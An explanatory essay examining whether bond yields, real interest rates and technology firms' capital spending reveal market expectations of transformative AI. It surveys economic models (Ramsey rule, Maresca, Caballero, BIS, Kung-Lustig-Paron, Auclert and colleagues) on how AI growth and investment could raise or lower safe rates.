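A market price can reflect only what traders have thought about. One commenter on Chow and colleagues' appendix on stock prices pointed out that investment firms reward analysts for picking shares that rise, and that no firm pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide whether to spend their money. A commenter on *AGI and the EMH* doubted that traders had any probability of transformative AI in mind. Another pointed out that staff at the trading firm Jane Street read about AI risk online. Someone replied that the firm doesn't make bets on interest rates that last for years, so an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

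Defenders of using bond prices as a signal replied that it doesn't matter whether traders have dismissed transformative AI or never considered it. If it is coming soon, both groups are missing a chance to profit, which gives traders a reason to investigate it.

The two sides also argued about the Covid-19 pandemic. US stocks began to crash on February 20, 2020. Critics thought this was late, because a forum post had warned about the virus on January 26 and some readers were stocking up on supplies by February 6. Defenders answered that February 21 was the first day when at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. Even if the critics are right, the market was less than four weeks late. But everyone knew that a pandemic would show its effects within months, so traders could expect to profit soon, which makes the case weak evidence about how markets treat an event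 that might be ten years away.

Lack of attention is also a weaker explanation now than it was in 2023. The asset manager AllianceBernstein wrote in *Proof Pending* (2026) that high long-term bond yields suggest investors expect AI to raise growth for a long time, though it was unsure whether AI would do so. Professional investors now connect AI with bond yields, but AllianceBernstein was discussing faster productivity growth, not extinction or growth of 30% a year.

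### What technology firms' spending implies

If bond prices are a poor guide to beliefs about AI, spending by the companies that build it may be a better one. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how productive these companies must expect AI to be. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The paper uses forecasts of $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027.

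They assume that firms invest until the last dollar just breaks even. In their model, a firm that becomes twice as productive then wants twice as much equipment. AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so $155 billion of yearly replacement implies a stock of $620 billion before the boom. Suppose productivity is multiplied by x. The firms expand their stock to x times $620 billion in the first year and replace a quarter of it in each of the next three. Their total investment over the four years from 2024 to 2027 is:

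620 × (0.25 + x − 1 + 0.75x) = 2,452

The $2,452 billion on the right is their actual and forecast spending, and the equation gives x = 2.69. The spending makes sense if AI has made this part of the economy about 2.7 times as productive. Because that part started as only about 3% of the economy, this adds 5% to GDP by 2030.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for further booms of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030:

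| Further booms | Chance | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the first row comes from the investment data. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter says that nobody knows what comes next and that a coin flip is the best way to model that. The two larger figures illustrate what might happen, and the spending doesn't show that firms expect them.

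Wachter and Wachter calculate their long-run growth estimate of about 7% a year differently. They add a 5% premium for the risk of stocks to a 30-year TIPS yield of 2.7%, then subtract the stock market's dividend yield of 1.06%. The result, just under 7%, is how fast dividends must grow to justify share prices. With a 3% premium, the result would be less than 5%. Whatever the right premium, the estimate can't serve as an independent check on the bond market because the calculation includes a bond yield. In their model, the whole economy reaches the estimated growth rate only once AI makes up nearly all of it.

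The 2.7 figure depends on firms investing sensibly. Wachter and Wachter mention the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s, when companies built far more than customers then needed. Firms may also be racing, each building as if it will win the whole market. Calculated for each firm separately, the required productivity gain ranges from 2 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. These gains are large even if each firm expects to be the only survivor. But a firm that wrongly expects to win would spend just as much, so the calculation measures managers' hopes better than it measures what AI will deliver.

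### When spending and bond yields disagree

Spending of a trillion dollars a year conflicts much less than it appears to with the 30-year real yield of 2.7% that Wachter and Wachter use, or even with the 3.3% of early December 2026. If consumption rises by 5% by 2030 and then grows at its usual pace, the Ramsey rule with an aversion of 1 adds only about 0.2 points to the 30-year yield. Investors could therefore fully agree with the technology firms without anyone being able to see it in bond prices. The mix of coin flips would add about 0.7 points to the 30-year yield and 2 points to the 10-year yield, so it would be easier to detect in the 10-year yield.

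Wachter and Wachter expect an even smaller effect on safe rates, because uncertainty makes people want safe assets. In their model, if investors are fairly risk-averse, the safe rate rises by about half a percentage point and the extra return on stocks by about 3 percentage points, even when AI dominates the economy. They estimate that faster growth could also lower Treasury yields by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points by making government debt easier to repay, so yields might rise very little or even fall.

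Jakob's argument offers one explanation for any real disagreement that remains between firms and bond investors. A company that believes in AI can build data centers and earn revenue from them for years before AI transforms anything, while a bond trader has to wait for other investors to change their minds. Beliefs about AI should therefore affect investment sooner than they affect bond yields. The other explanation is that the firms are wrong. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that their productivity has to reach 2.7 times its old level by 2030 to justify the spending. Even if it does, bond investors won't necessarily have been wrong, because a gain of that size adds so little to a 30-year yield.

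## The view that rapid AI growth could leave safe rates low

The Ramsey rule treats an economy as a single household that expects to get richer, knows how fast, and benefits less from each extra dollar as its wealth grows. Some economists drop one of these assumptions and find that growth can accelerate while safe rates stay flat or fall. Several of them want to explain Andrews and Farboodi's finding that long-term yields have tended to fall around the release of new AI models. If these economists are right, a low real yield is weaker evidence against an AI boom than Chow, Halperin and Mazlish claimed.

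### Workers who can buy only safe assets

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, reports the most extreme result. In his 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most human labor and raises growth from 2% to 11% a year. The Ramsey rule, with impatience of 1% and an aversion of 1, would put the safe rate at 12%. In Maresca's baseline, the safe rate falls to nearly zero.

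This happens because the gains from growth don't reach everyone. Some people in the model live on their wages and can't buy shares or other risky assets. When they see automation coming, they save more, and only in safe assets. A passage quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* calls this "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". The Ramsey rule still applies to each of these workers individually, so one who expects her consumption to shrink by 3% a year is willing to lend at −2%. In the earlier hypothetical economy, where saving and borrowing both equal 100 at a rate of 2%, an extra 20 of saving would push the rate to zero.

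People who own shares have the opposite incentive. They expect to become much richer, and they could borrow the workers' savings for almost nothing, either to spend now or to buy more shares. The safe rate stays near zero only if they don't borrow enough to use up those savings. By holding back, they give up a large return, because the equity premium (the extra return on shares over safe assets) rises from 6% to over 20% in the model. A safe rate near zero wouldn't make AI cheap to build, because a company that sold shares to pay for a data center would have to offer its shareholders more than 20% a year.

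The result depends on the assumption that workers can't buy stocks. If they could, they would put some of their savings there instead, and the safe rate would fall less. American households have more of their wealth in stocks than they did after the dot-com bust, according to *Progress and peril* (2026), the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Workers also need to keep their jobs long enough to save. Once they lost their wages, they would have to sell safe assets to live on, which would push the rate back up. A government that taxed the owners of AI to support workers would also remove much of the reason for the extra saving.

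It isn't clear that workers fear losing their jobs to AI yet. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the global economy* that AI has so far displaced few workers, though unemployment rose by 0.75 percentage points between 2023 and 2025 in the countries best prepared for AI and stayed flat in the others. They think such fear might lead households to spend less, but point out that in standard models households spend more because they expect higher incomes.

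### A race to own AI

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In its model, AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and growth jumps to 30%. The wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. A parameter λ sets how strongly each household's share of AI labor depends on the capital it owns at that moment. If λ is 0, every household gets an equal share, and if λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labor.

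Capital then has a value beyond its ordinary return. Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI arrives next year, and a household with $100,000 of capital would then get a share of AI labor worth $500,000 to it today. With λ at 1, another $1,000 of capital would bring the household another $5,000 of AI labor if AI arrived. A 2% chance of $5,000 is worth $100, or 10% of the $1,000 invested. If capital also pays an ordinary return of 3%, nobody will lend for less than about 13%.

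Maresca calculates rates for two sets of beliefs about when AI will arrive, one from Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and one from the forecasting site Metaculus, which gives more weight to the next few years:

| Forecast | λ | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 (no race) | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Cotra | 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus | 0 (no race) | 3.07% | 5.66% |
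| Metaculus | 1 | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Metaculus | 4 | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Because the households are identical and all save more together, they consume less and end up with the same shares of AI labor as before. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. At the start, they save about 80% of output. Without the race, they would save less than usual and run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years. Maresca admits that an 80% saving rate is extreme and expects real households to react less.

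In both papers, people who fear for their wages save more, but they can buy different assets. In the 2025 paper, everyone can buy capital, and only capital gives its owner a share of AI labor, so borrowers have to offer high interest to attract lenders. In the 2026 paper, workers can't buy capital, so their savings go into safe assets and push the safe rate down.

The 2025 result also depends on bonds not counting toward a household's share of AI labor. If they counted as much as capital, the two would have to pay the same return, which would fall as households saved more and capital became plentiful. Which assumption is more realistic depends on what happens to prices when AI arrives. Someone holding Treasuries could sell them then and buy AI shares, but perhaps only after the shares had become far more expensive. The race makes sense for people who think they need to own AI before its price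 rises.

The 30-year real yield of 3.3% in early December 2026 is far below the 12% that the race would produce, and also below the 5.7% to 7.2% that the same forecasts imply without a race. So investors as a group either don't share these forecasts or don't behave as either version of the model assumes. According to Blockworks, Maresca says that his two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". That range is from about zero to 16%, so we can't tell from theory alone even whether AI would raise or lower the safe rate.

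### Owners who save most of their gains

Safe rates could also fall because the people who own AI save so much of what they earn from it. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes an economy of workers, who spend all their wages, and capitalists, who own all the capital. The capitalists enjoy being wealthy for its own sake, so they keep saving even when the return is low. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is:

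r = ρ / (1 + θW)

Here ρ is impatience, W is the capitalists' wealth, and θ measures how much they enjoy wealth itself. If impatience is 4% and θW is 1, the rate is 2%. If their wealth then triples, the rate falls to 1%.

In Caballero's model, AI makes the capitalists wealthier by doing tasks that workers used to do, so a larger share of total income goes to profits and a smaller share to wages. Wages still rise, because workers have more equipment to work with. As the capitalists save more, the interest rate falls, which makes it worthwhile to keep a larger stock of AI capital. The economy can therefore settle with either little AI capital and a higher rate or a lot of AI capital and a lower rate.

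To move from the first state to the second, the economy needs a boom in which investors overvalue AI companies. High share prices encourage companies to build, which raises the interest rate because capitalists have to put off their own spending to pay for it. If companies have installed enough capital by the time share prices fall back, the economy moves on to the low-rate state; otherwise it returns to where it started. In this account, the real rate can be high during the boom and low afterwards.

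A 30-year bond covers both the boom and the years after it. If the real rate were 5% for five years of boom and 1.5% for the next twenty-five, the average would be only about 2.1%. Bond investors would accept such a low yield during the boom only if they expected rates to fall. But the boom in Caballero's model happens because investors treat a temporary high return on capital as permanent, so bond investors would have to forecast better than stock investors.

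The low rate depends on θ, which is zero if capitalists want wealth only for what it can buy. In that case, the rate goes back to 4% however rich they become. In the low-rate state, the economy has also stopped growing. While consumption is still growing, each extra point of growth adds a point to the rate, as in the Ramsey rule with an aversion of 1. Caballero's model therefore shows how AI could leave the economy larger with a lower interest rate, but not how rates could stay low during decades of very fast growth. He chose his numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they aren't a forecast of how far the rate would fall.

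There is good evidence that the rich save a larger share of their income. Among Americans born around the same time, the top 10% save a share 10 to 20 percentage points higher than the bottom 90% do, according to Harvard Magazine. If AI moved a tenth of national income from the bottom 90% to the top 10%, and the recipients saved like today's rich, total saving would rise by 1% to 2% of national income. That is a large increase, but it would take an enormous shift in income, and companies building data centers would compete for the money. Silicon Continent's *r without g*, a newsletter article on interest rates and European growth, names rising inequality as the only factor that would counter AI's upward pressure on rates.

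### The natural rate in 2040

The BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul combines several of these effects in one model, which BIS uses to simulate the natural rate, or r*, under four scenarios. As in Caballero's model, workers spend more of each extra dollar than capital owners do. Rungcharoenkitkul's model adds firms that pay for new automation only if they expect enough customers.

| Scenario | Growth | Natural rate |
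|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% | Stays at its level before AI |
| Limited productivity boost | Rises by a constant amount | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below 2% | Rises, then falls below its level before AI |

In the demand bottleneck, automation takes income from workers, who would have spent most of it. Firms expect fewer customers and stop paying for further automation. They want to borrow less, so r* falls. Growth is also low by then, so this scenario doesn't combine rapid growth with low rates for long. Whether it happens depends on how much AI companies rely on ordinary consumers, how quickly competition cuts their profits, and how fast their products become obsolete. If AI companies could sell mostly to each other, to governments and to the rich, the bottleneck might never appear.

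All four natural rates for 2040, including the one for transformative AI, are between 0% and 2%, much lower than the 30-year rate of 5.9% that Chow and colleagues' model gives for Cotra's forecast. The comparison is loose because the natural rates are short-term, but it suggests that an economy can be on the way to explosive growth without r* having risen much by 2040. The BIS growth chart covers the years to 2060 and its scale ends at 5%, so the acceleration by 2040 is presumably far smaller than a sudden jump to 30%.

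Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, says the critical question is whether AI raises output once or makes it grow faster for a long time. A 10% gain in output spread over five years adds about 2 percentage points to annual growth during those years and nothing afterwards. Under the Ramsey rule with an aversion of 1, that gain would add only about a third of a point to a 30-year yield.

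### Safer government debt

Faster growth raises tax revenue and makes government debt easier to repay, so investors may accept a lower yield on Treasuries for reasons unrelated to household saving. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimate the effect with figures from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue, while mandatory spending falls by $43 billion. The CBO estimates that the deficit rises by $388 billion, less than the gap between those two figures, probably because slower growth also lowers interest rates and so reduces interest payments on the debt.

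The same arithmetic works in reverse when growth is faster. Revenue grows slightly faster than the economy because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Spending on Medicare and Medicaid depends mainly on the number of older people, and Social Security benefits follow prices instead of wages once someone starts collecting them. The government therefore keeps most of the extra revenue.

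Kung, Lustig and Paron treat the national debt as a claim on future budget surpluses before interest payments. An extra 0.1 percentage points of growth raises the value of that claim by $1.3 trillion, about 4% of the debt's $32.1 trillion market value. An extra 0.5 points adds $6.5 trillion and leaves the debt near 124% of GDP in 2055, instead of 172%. These estimates account for faster growth raising real interest rates. If rates stayed the same, the gains would be about twice as large.

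They say the $1.3 trillion gain would lower nominal yields by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced it in, but elsewhere in the same post they put the fall at 101. The higher figure is what a 4% gain implies for debt with an average duration of about four years. By their breakdown, nearly two fifths of the fall would come from lower expected inflation, and the rest from a lower term premium and from investors paying more for safe, easily sold bonds. Real yields would therefore fall by about 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. Under the Ramsey rule with an aversion of 1, an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise them by only 0.1 points.

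Safer debt could therefore matter more than consumption smoothing for a small increase in growth, but not for a very large one. A Treasury bond pays a fixed amount, and once investors are sure of getting it, better public finances can't make it any safer. If growth rose to 30%, the Ramsey rule would add 28 points to the real rate, while better public finances could remove at most the part of the yield that compensates investors for risk. Bondholders also can't collect more than the Treasury has promised them, which limits another of their arguments, that bondholders gain from uncertainty. They base it on a calculation that an extra point of growth would raise the value of the debt by 108%, while a point less would lower it by only 87%. Owners of ordinary Treasuries could gain further if prices fell, but owners of TIPS couldn't, because TIPS already adjust for inflation.

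Congress could also spend the gains. Kung, Lustig and Paron call this the obvious risk and cite as an example the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. Their valuation already relies on a lot of future restraint. Expected deficits over the next thirty years have a present value of −$12.5 trillion, so the entire value of the debt comes from surpluses that investors expect after 2055.

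AI might offset much of its own benefit to the budget. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, lists five ways this could happen: longer lives, more support for displaced workers, a shift from wages to profits that lowers the average tax rate, higher interest rates, and an AI arms race. Bove (2026), covering the research for *Fortune*, reports that AI could cut the deficit by $2.2 trillion by 2036 but that more than half of the saving could vanish. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes modeling by Yale's Budget Lab in which the debt levels off as a share of the economy only if growth is strong and mass unemployment doesn't follow. The workers in Maresca's model save because they expect to lose their wages, the outcome that helps the government's budget least. So the effects of unequal gains and of safer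 debt can't simply be added together.

### Saving against bad outcomes

The Ramsey rule in its simplest form assumes that people know how fast their consumption will grow. If they don't, they save more as a precaution, because an extra dollar is worth more to them in a bad year than it loses in value in a good one. When yearly growth follows a bell curve and is independent from year to year, the rule gains another term (leaving out extinction risk):

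r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ²

real rate = impatience + (aversion × average growth) − ½ × (aversion² × variance of growth)

Here σ is the standard deviation of growth, a measure of how far growth usually is from its average. If impatience is 1%, aversion is 2, and growth averages 2% with a σ of 2%, the last term subtracts only 0.08 points and the rate is 4.9%. If AI doubles average growth to 4% and raises σ to 15%, the growth term rises from 4 points to 8, but the last term now subtracts 4.5 points, so the rate falls to 4.5%. This takes an extraordinary amount of risk, because consumption would drop by a tenth or more in about one year in six.

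Lasting uncertainty has a larger effect on long bonds. Suppose instead that growth will be the same every year, and investors expect 4%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Forecast errors build up over the life of a bond, so this uncertainty lowers the 30-year yield by 4.1 points, enough to cancel the effect of faster growth, but lowers the 10-year yield by only about 1.4 points. Precautionary saving of this kind should therefore push the 30-year yield well below the 10-year yield. But in early December 2026, the 30-year yield was about 0.4 points higher. The effect is not visible in these yields, though a higher term premium on the 30-year bond could be hiding it.

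Almost all of the effect comes from the chance that things go badly. In the example, the economy has only a 6% chance of shrinking for thirty years, but those outcomes account for about half of the bond's price. If AI could only make people richer than they would have been without it, it could never make an extra dollar worth more to them. Uncertainty might then cancel most of the rise in yields, but it couldn't push them below their old level. That is why a 20% chance of 30% growth still raised the 30-year yield in the earlier example, even though the prospect was very uncertain.

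In the model that Wachter and Wachter fitted to technology companies' spending, AI can only help, so the safe rate still rises, but only by the half a percentage point mentioned earlier. Under the plain Ramsey rule, the model's long-run growth of about 7% would raise the rate by about 5 points. The rise is smaller in the model because investors care most about the outcomes in which the booms never come. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, a briefing on the research, describes this as heavy precautionary saving and notes that the model leaves out AI's possible harms.

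The asset manager PIMCO, in *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, argues that precautionary saving and better public finances could lower neutral rates over the next several years, even if AI raises growth in the long run. PIMCO is best known for its bond funds, which would gain if it were right. Andrews and Farboodi find that changes in uncertainty about growth don't appear to drive the yield movements they measured, which is some evidence against the argument about precautionary saving.

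### Growth that comes as new products

In all of these arguments, an extra dollar is worth less to people who have more. Nicholas Decker questions this in a passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published in January 2025 as *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* Growth gives people new and better things to buy, as well as more of what they already buy. Decker argues that if goods become much better at the same price, a dollar will buy more enjoyment in the future than it does today. People would then want to save more, so the approach of advanced AI could lower interest rates.

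A simple case shows how this changes the Ramsey rule. Someone spends $100 a day on one kind of good, and each extra dollar spent on that good is worth less the more of it she already has. Later she can afford to spend $200 a day. If there is still only one kind of good, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her as before. But if someone has invented a second kind that she likes equally well, she spends $100 on each, and an extra dollar is worth as much as it ever was. When all goods are alike in this way, the rule becomes:

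r = ρ + γ × (growth of spending − growth in the number of goods)

If spending grows by 10% a year and the number of different goods grows by 8%, the safe rate is the same as in an ordinary economy with 2% growth. If the number of different goods grows faster than spending, the safe rate falls below the rate of impatience.

Philip Trammell's *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) gives an example in which a valuable invention slows measured growth. An economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by only 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, plus the music, so they are better off. But they have so much food that they spend more and more of their money on music, and measured growth falls toward 1%. With impatience of 1% and an aversion of 2, the real rate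 would fall from 11% toward 3%.

Trammell thinks something like this could happen with AI. When research is spread over more products, each one improves more slowly, and companies produce new products in small quantities at first. He writes that self-replicating, general-purpose robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse. If he is right, bond yields would be a poor guide to how far technology will advance, even if they accurately reflected expected growth.

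The objection works only if new products arrive fast enough relative to growth. If AI mainly makes existing things such as legal advice, software and medical diagnosis cheaper, an extra dollar would still lose value as people get richer. New products also often replace old ones instead of adding to them, as streaming replaced video rental. Historical evidence suggests, though not conclusively, that an extra dollar loses value even when new products keep arriving. A commenter under *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a forum post that also makes the new-goods argument, judges that new goods have slowed this fall in value but haven't stopped it. The past two centuries brought many new products, so for the objection to hold, AI would have to add more of them for each point of growth than electricity, cars and computers did.

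### What bond yields could still show

Low yields would still be some evidence that investors don't expect extinction soon, because none of these models removes extinction risk from the Ramsey rule. But a moderate extinction risk adds so little to a 30-year yield that precautionary saving or safer government debt could offset the increase.

Yields would still be evidence against a confident and widely shared expectation of 30% growth. The models that put numbers on AI growth and keep safe rates low assume much slower growth: 11% in Maresca's 2026 paper, about 7% in Wachter and Wachter's, and at most one extra percentage point in the calculations by Kung, Lustig and Paron. Rates rise steeply in Maresca's 2025 model, which has 30% growth. The new-goods argument could in principle offset the effect of any growth rate on safe rates, but at 30% a year the number of products would have to double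 about every two and a half years.

The signal from real interest rates is weakest when growth is roughly 5% to 11% and its benefits go mostly to the owners of capital. Halperin thought that an expectation of 10% growth would certainly raise rates a lot, but in Maresca's model, yields are slightly lower at every maturity with 11% growth. Halperin's prediction is more plausible if most bondholders expect to share in the gains, and Maresca's is more plausible if they expect AI to take their wages.

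Share prices could help to settle this. In both Maresca's 2026 model and Wachter and Wachter's, investors demand a much larger premium for holding shares, so the premium should already be rising if investors expect the risky, unequal boom these models describe. But BIS finds that the premium on the largest US stocks has fallen markedly since the pandemic. Low yields in those years are therefore unlikely to have hidden a widespread expectation of such a boom.

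Share prices also help explain why a yield has moved. If investors lost confidence in AI, yields and the prices of AI shares would probably fall together. If they instead became more confident that AI would replace workers, yields could fall while AI shares rose.

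## The view that AI investment raises rates and slows its own first years

AI can also raise real rates because of what companies are building now, whatever households believe about the future. A company has to build a data center before it can sell anything from it, and it needs steel, chips, electricity and skilled workers that someone else would otherwise have used. An AI boom therefore adds a lot to investment and little to income in its first years. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) quotes Minneapolis Fed economist Alisdair McKay as saying that for now the economy is mainly "building the machine". McKay doesn't expect AI's productivity gains to make data centers easier to build.

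A country's investment equals its private saving, minus the government's deficit, plus what it borrows from abroad. For AI companies to invest more, households must spend less, the government must borrow less, foreigners must lend more, or someone else must drop a project. Real rates rise until enough of this happens. Higher rates also make new data centers more expensive to finance, which slows the boom. Robertson quotes Matt King, founder of the research firm Satori Insights, who expects real yields to keep rising "until they choke off the borrowing which has been driving them".

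### How much AI companies spend and borrow

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Fortune*'s October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Robertson puts the US budget deficit at $1.9 trillion, or around 6% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. The four companies' plans total about $740 billion, or about 2.3% of US GDP.

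Horwich reports that spending, including Oracle's, should rise from $200 billion in 2024 to nearly $1 trillion in 2027, or from about 0.7% of GDP to about 3%. Total private investment in the United States is about $5.5 trillion a year. Goldman Sachs expects $7.6 trillion of AI investment over five years, according to Reuters columnist Mike Dolan.

Borrowing has grown even faster. The hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest data centers) issued almost $220 billion of bonds from January to mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. At that pace they would issue about $350 billion for the full year, which is still less than a fifth of the federal deficit.

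Bond issues understate the demand for savings, though. If Microsoft pays for a data center out of its profits, it has less left for dividends and share buybacks, so its shareholders have less to put into bonds or other companies. The data center uses the same amount of saving either way, so total investment spending is the better measure.

Companies also import much of the hardware. When an American company buys servers from Taiwan, the seller receives dollars. If it lends those dollars back to the United States instead of buying American goods, foreign saving has financed the servers. Imports therefore spread the demand for saving across the world without removing it.

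### Working out the rise in rates

The size of the rise depends on how easily other people give way:

rise in real rate = extra investment ÷ (saving drawn in + other investment displaced, per point of rate)

Suppose AI raises investment by 3% of GDP. That is somewhat more than the five companies' expected increase between 2024 and 2027, to allow for spending on power stations and by smaller firms. If each percentage-point rise in the real interest rate draws in saving worth 0.5% of GDP and stops other projects worth another 0.5%, the rate has to rise by 3 points. If the two effects total 3% of GDP per point, it has to rise by only 1 point.

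AI may also reduce saving by raising stock prices. The S&P 500 rose 80% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and late July 2026. McKay estimates that people spend about 3 cents a year out of each extra dollar of stock wealth, which would raise consumption by 0.5% to 1% of GDP. That spending competes with data centers for workers and materials.

Foreign savers have the opposite effect on the calculation. The United States makes up a little more than a quarter of the world economy, so 3% of its GDP is only about 0.8% of the world's. If savers and builders everywhere responded as readily as Americans, the rise would be much smaller:

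| Extra demand for savings | Rise if the response is 1% of GDP per point | Rise if the response is 3% of GDP per point |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment of 3% of US GDP, met within the US | 3 points | 1 point |
| The same, plus extra consumption of 0.75% of GDP | 3.75 points | 1.25 points |
| AI investment of 3% of US GDP, met by the whole world | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The actual rise probably falls between the American and the worldwide figures, because investors can lend abroad but keep much of their money at home. Other countries are also building data centers and borrowing for defense.

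These increases last only as long as the extra investment does. If the real rate were 3 points higher for five years and then returned to normal, the 10-year yield would rise by 1.5 points and the 30-year yield by 0.5. A 1-point increase over the same period would add 0.5 points to the 10-year yield and less than 0.2 to the 30-year yield. A temporary building boom should therefore raise the 10-year yield more than the 30-year yield.

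Horwich finds that private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housing and, to a lesser extent, other construction have shrunk while spending on computing equipment has soared. AI companies may have outbid builders for money and materials. But the Fed had also raised rates to fight inflation, which discourages housebuilding, so AI companies may partly have used workers and savings that were already free. In that case, their investment would have raised rates less. If housing recovers while AI investment keeps growing, competition for workers and savings will increase.

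Some of the adjustment happens through prices instead of interest rates. According to Liberty Street Economics, AI demand has pushed up prices over the past two years, including those of memory chips. Horwich writes that Apple raised the price of the iPad Air by 25% in June 2026, and that both Apple and Nintendo blamed the cost of memory and storage. When chips cost more, companies can buy fewer of them with the same data center budget, which slows the buildout even if interest rates don't change.

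### What published estimates imply

Estimates of the long-run effect of extra borrowing are much smaller. Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand*, look at the whole stock of wealth instead of each year's saving. Assets in the United States were worth 637% of GDP in 2024. In their model, a one-point rise in the average return increases the demand for assets by about 7.6%. It also reduces the supply by about 20%, because companies want less capital and investors pay less for future profits. Together these responses close a gap between supply and demand of about 176% of GDP. An extra 1% of GDP in assets therefore raises the rate by 1/176 of a point, or 0.57 basis points.

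That figure is for government debt, but data centers also add to the assets that someone has to own. Five years of extra investment at 3% of GDP would add 15% of GDP if nothing wore out:

| Estimate | Rise in rate per 1% of GDP in extra assets | Rise from 15% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Auclert and colleagues | 0.57 basis points | 9 basis points |
| Rachel | 1 to 2 basis points | 15 to 30 basis points |
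| Congressional Budget Office | 2 basis points | 30 basis points |
| Top of the usual range of estimates | 4 basis points | 60 basis points |

Because AI equipment loses about a quarter of its value each year, the stock after five years would be closer to 9% of GDP, and the effects would be about two fifths smaller. Even the highest estimate would then be below 40 basis points.

These figures are far below 1 to 3 points mainly because they allow people plenty of time to adjust. In Auclert and colleagues' model, a one-point rise in interest rates eventually makes people want to hold about 48% of GDP more in assets. Building up that wealth over sixteen years would take extra saving of 3% of GDP a year, but only 1% a year if it took forty-eight years. The lower response in the calculation above therefore assumes that savers adjust very slowly or that higher rates displace little other investment.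 Auclert and colleagues think that extra debt probably affects rates less in the long run than in the short run.

Part of the adjustment in their model comes from falling share prices. A higher rate makes existing companies worth less, which reduces the supply of assets right away. But the fall in value frees electricians to work on data centers only once shareholders feel poorer and cut their spending.

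Higher rates don't necessarily make people save more. They give people a reason to delay spending, but someone saving for retirement also needs to put aside less when her money earns more. Auclert and colleagues assume people are moderately willing to delay spending, but they mention evidence that the true willingness may be close to zero. In that case, a one-percentage-point rise in rates would make people want to hold about 8% less wealth instead of 7.6% more. Each extra 1% of GDP in assets would then raise the rate by about 1.3 basis points, and all of the adjustment would have to come from other investors.

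Forecasts that AI will have a large effect on interest rates depend on more than construction. Rachel (2025) models AI as faster productivity growth, more powerful large companies and the automation of some work. He says in the podcast by Eberly and colleagues that together these could easily raise the natural rate by a percentage point. MNI's *US Neutral Rate Likely To Remain Low* (2025) reports that he expects this to take about five years, as companies want more capital and households want to save less. His estimate for government debt implies that extra assets worth 15% of GDP would add 0.3 points at most, so most of the increase must come from growth and profits.

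Auclert and colleagues also find that growth matters more than the amount of borrowing. In their model, slower productivity growth has lowered real rates by about 1.25 percentage points since 1950. Silicon Continent uses a slightly lower figure from an earlier version of the paper and concludes that AI would raise rates by about that much if it reversed the slowdown.

Many private forecasters expect AI to raise the natural rate, and Dolan reports that Barclays and the Institute of International Finance are among them. Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard is less sure, because estimates of the natural rate have closely followed the share of GDP that goes to wages, and that share is still falling. He thinks the talk of permanently higher bond yields is probably wrong unless the wage share recovers. The correlation is weak evidence on its own, because both series have drifted down for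 decades, but it fits the models in which unequal gains from AI hold rates down.

### A model in which rates fall before they rise

*From Servers to Rates* (Melina and Villa, 2025), an IMF working paper, models the US economy and finds that a boom in computing investment lowers the natural rate in the first years.

The model separates computing capital, meaning computers, software and communications equipment, from other capital. Computing capital wears out more than twice as fast. A boom starts when a dollar of investment begins to produce more computing capital than before. Companies gradually invest more, and households see that investment will pay well, so they spend less and save more. The extra saving pushes the natural rate down. Later, the new equipment raises incomes, people spend more, and the rate climbs above where it started.

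So the boom generates much of its own saving, contrary to what the capital-demand argument assumes. But Horwich notes that the US personal saving rate has generally fallen since AI caught the public's attention and is now near a historic low.

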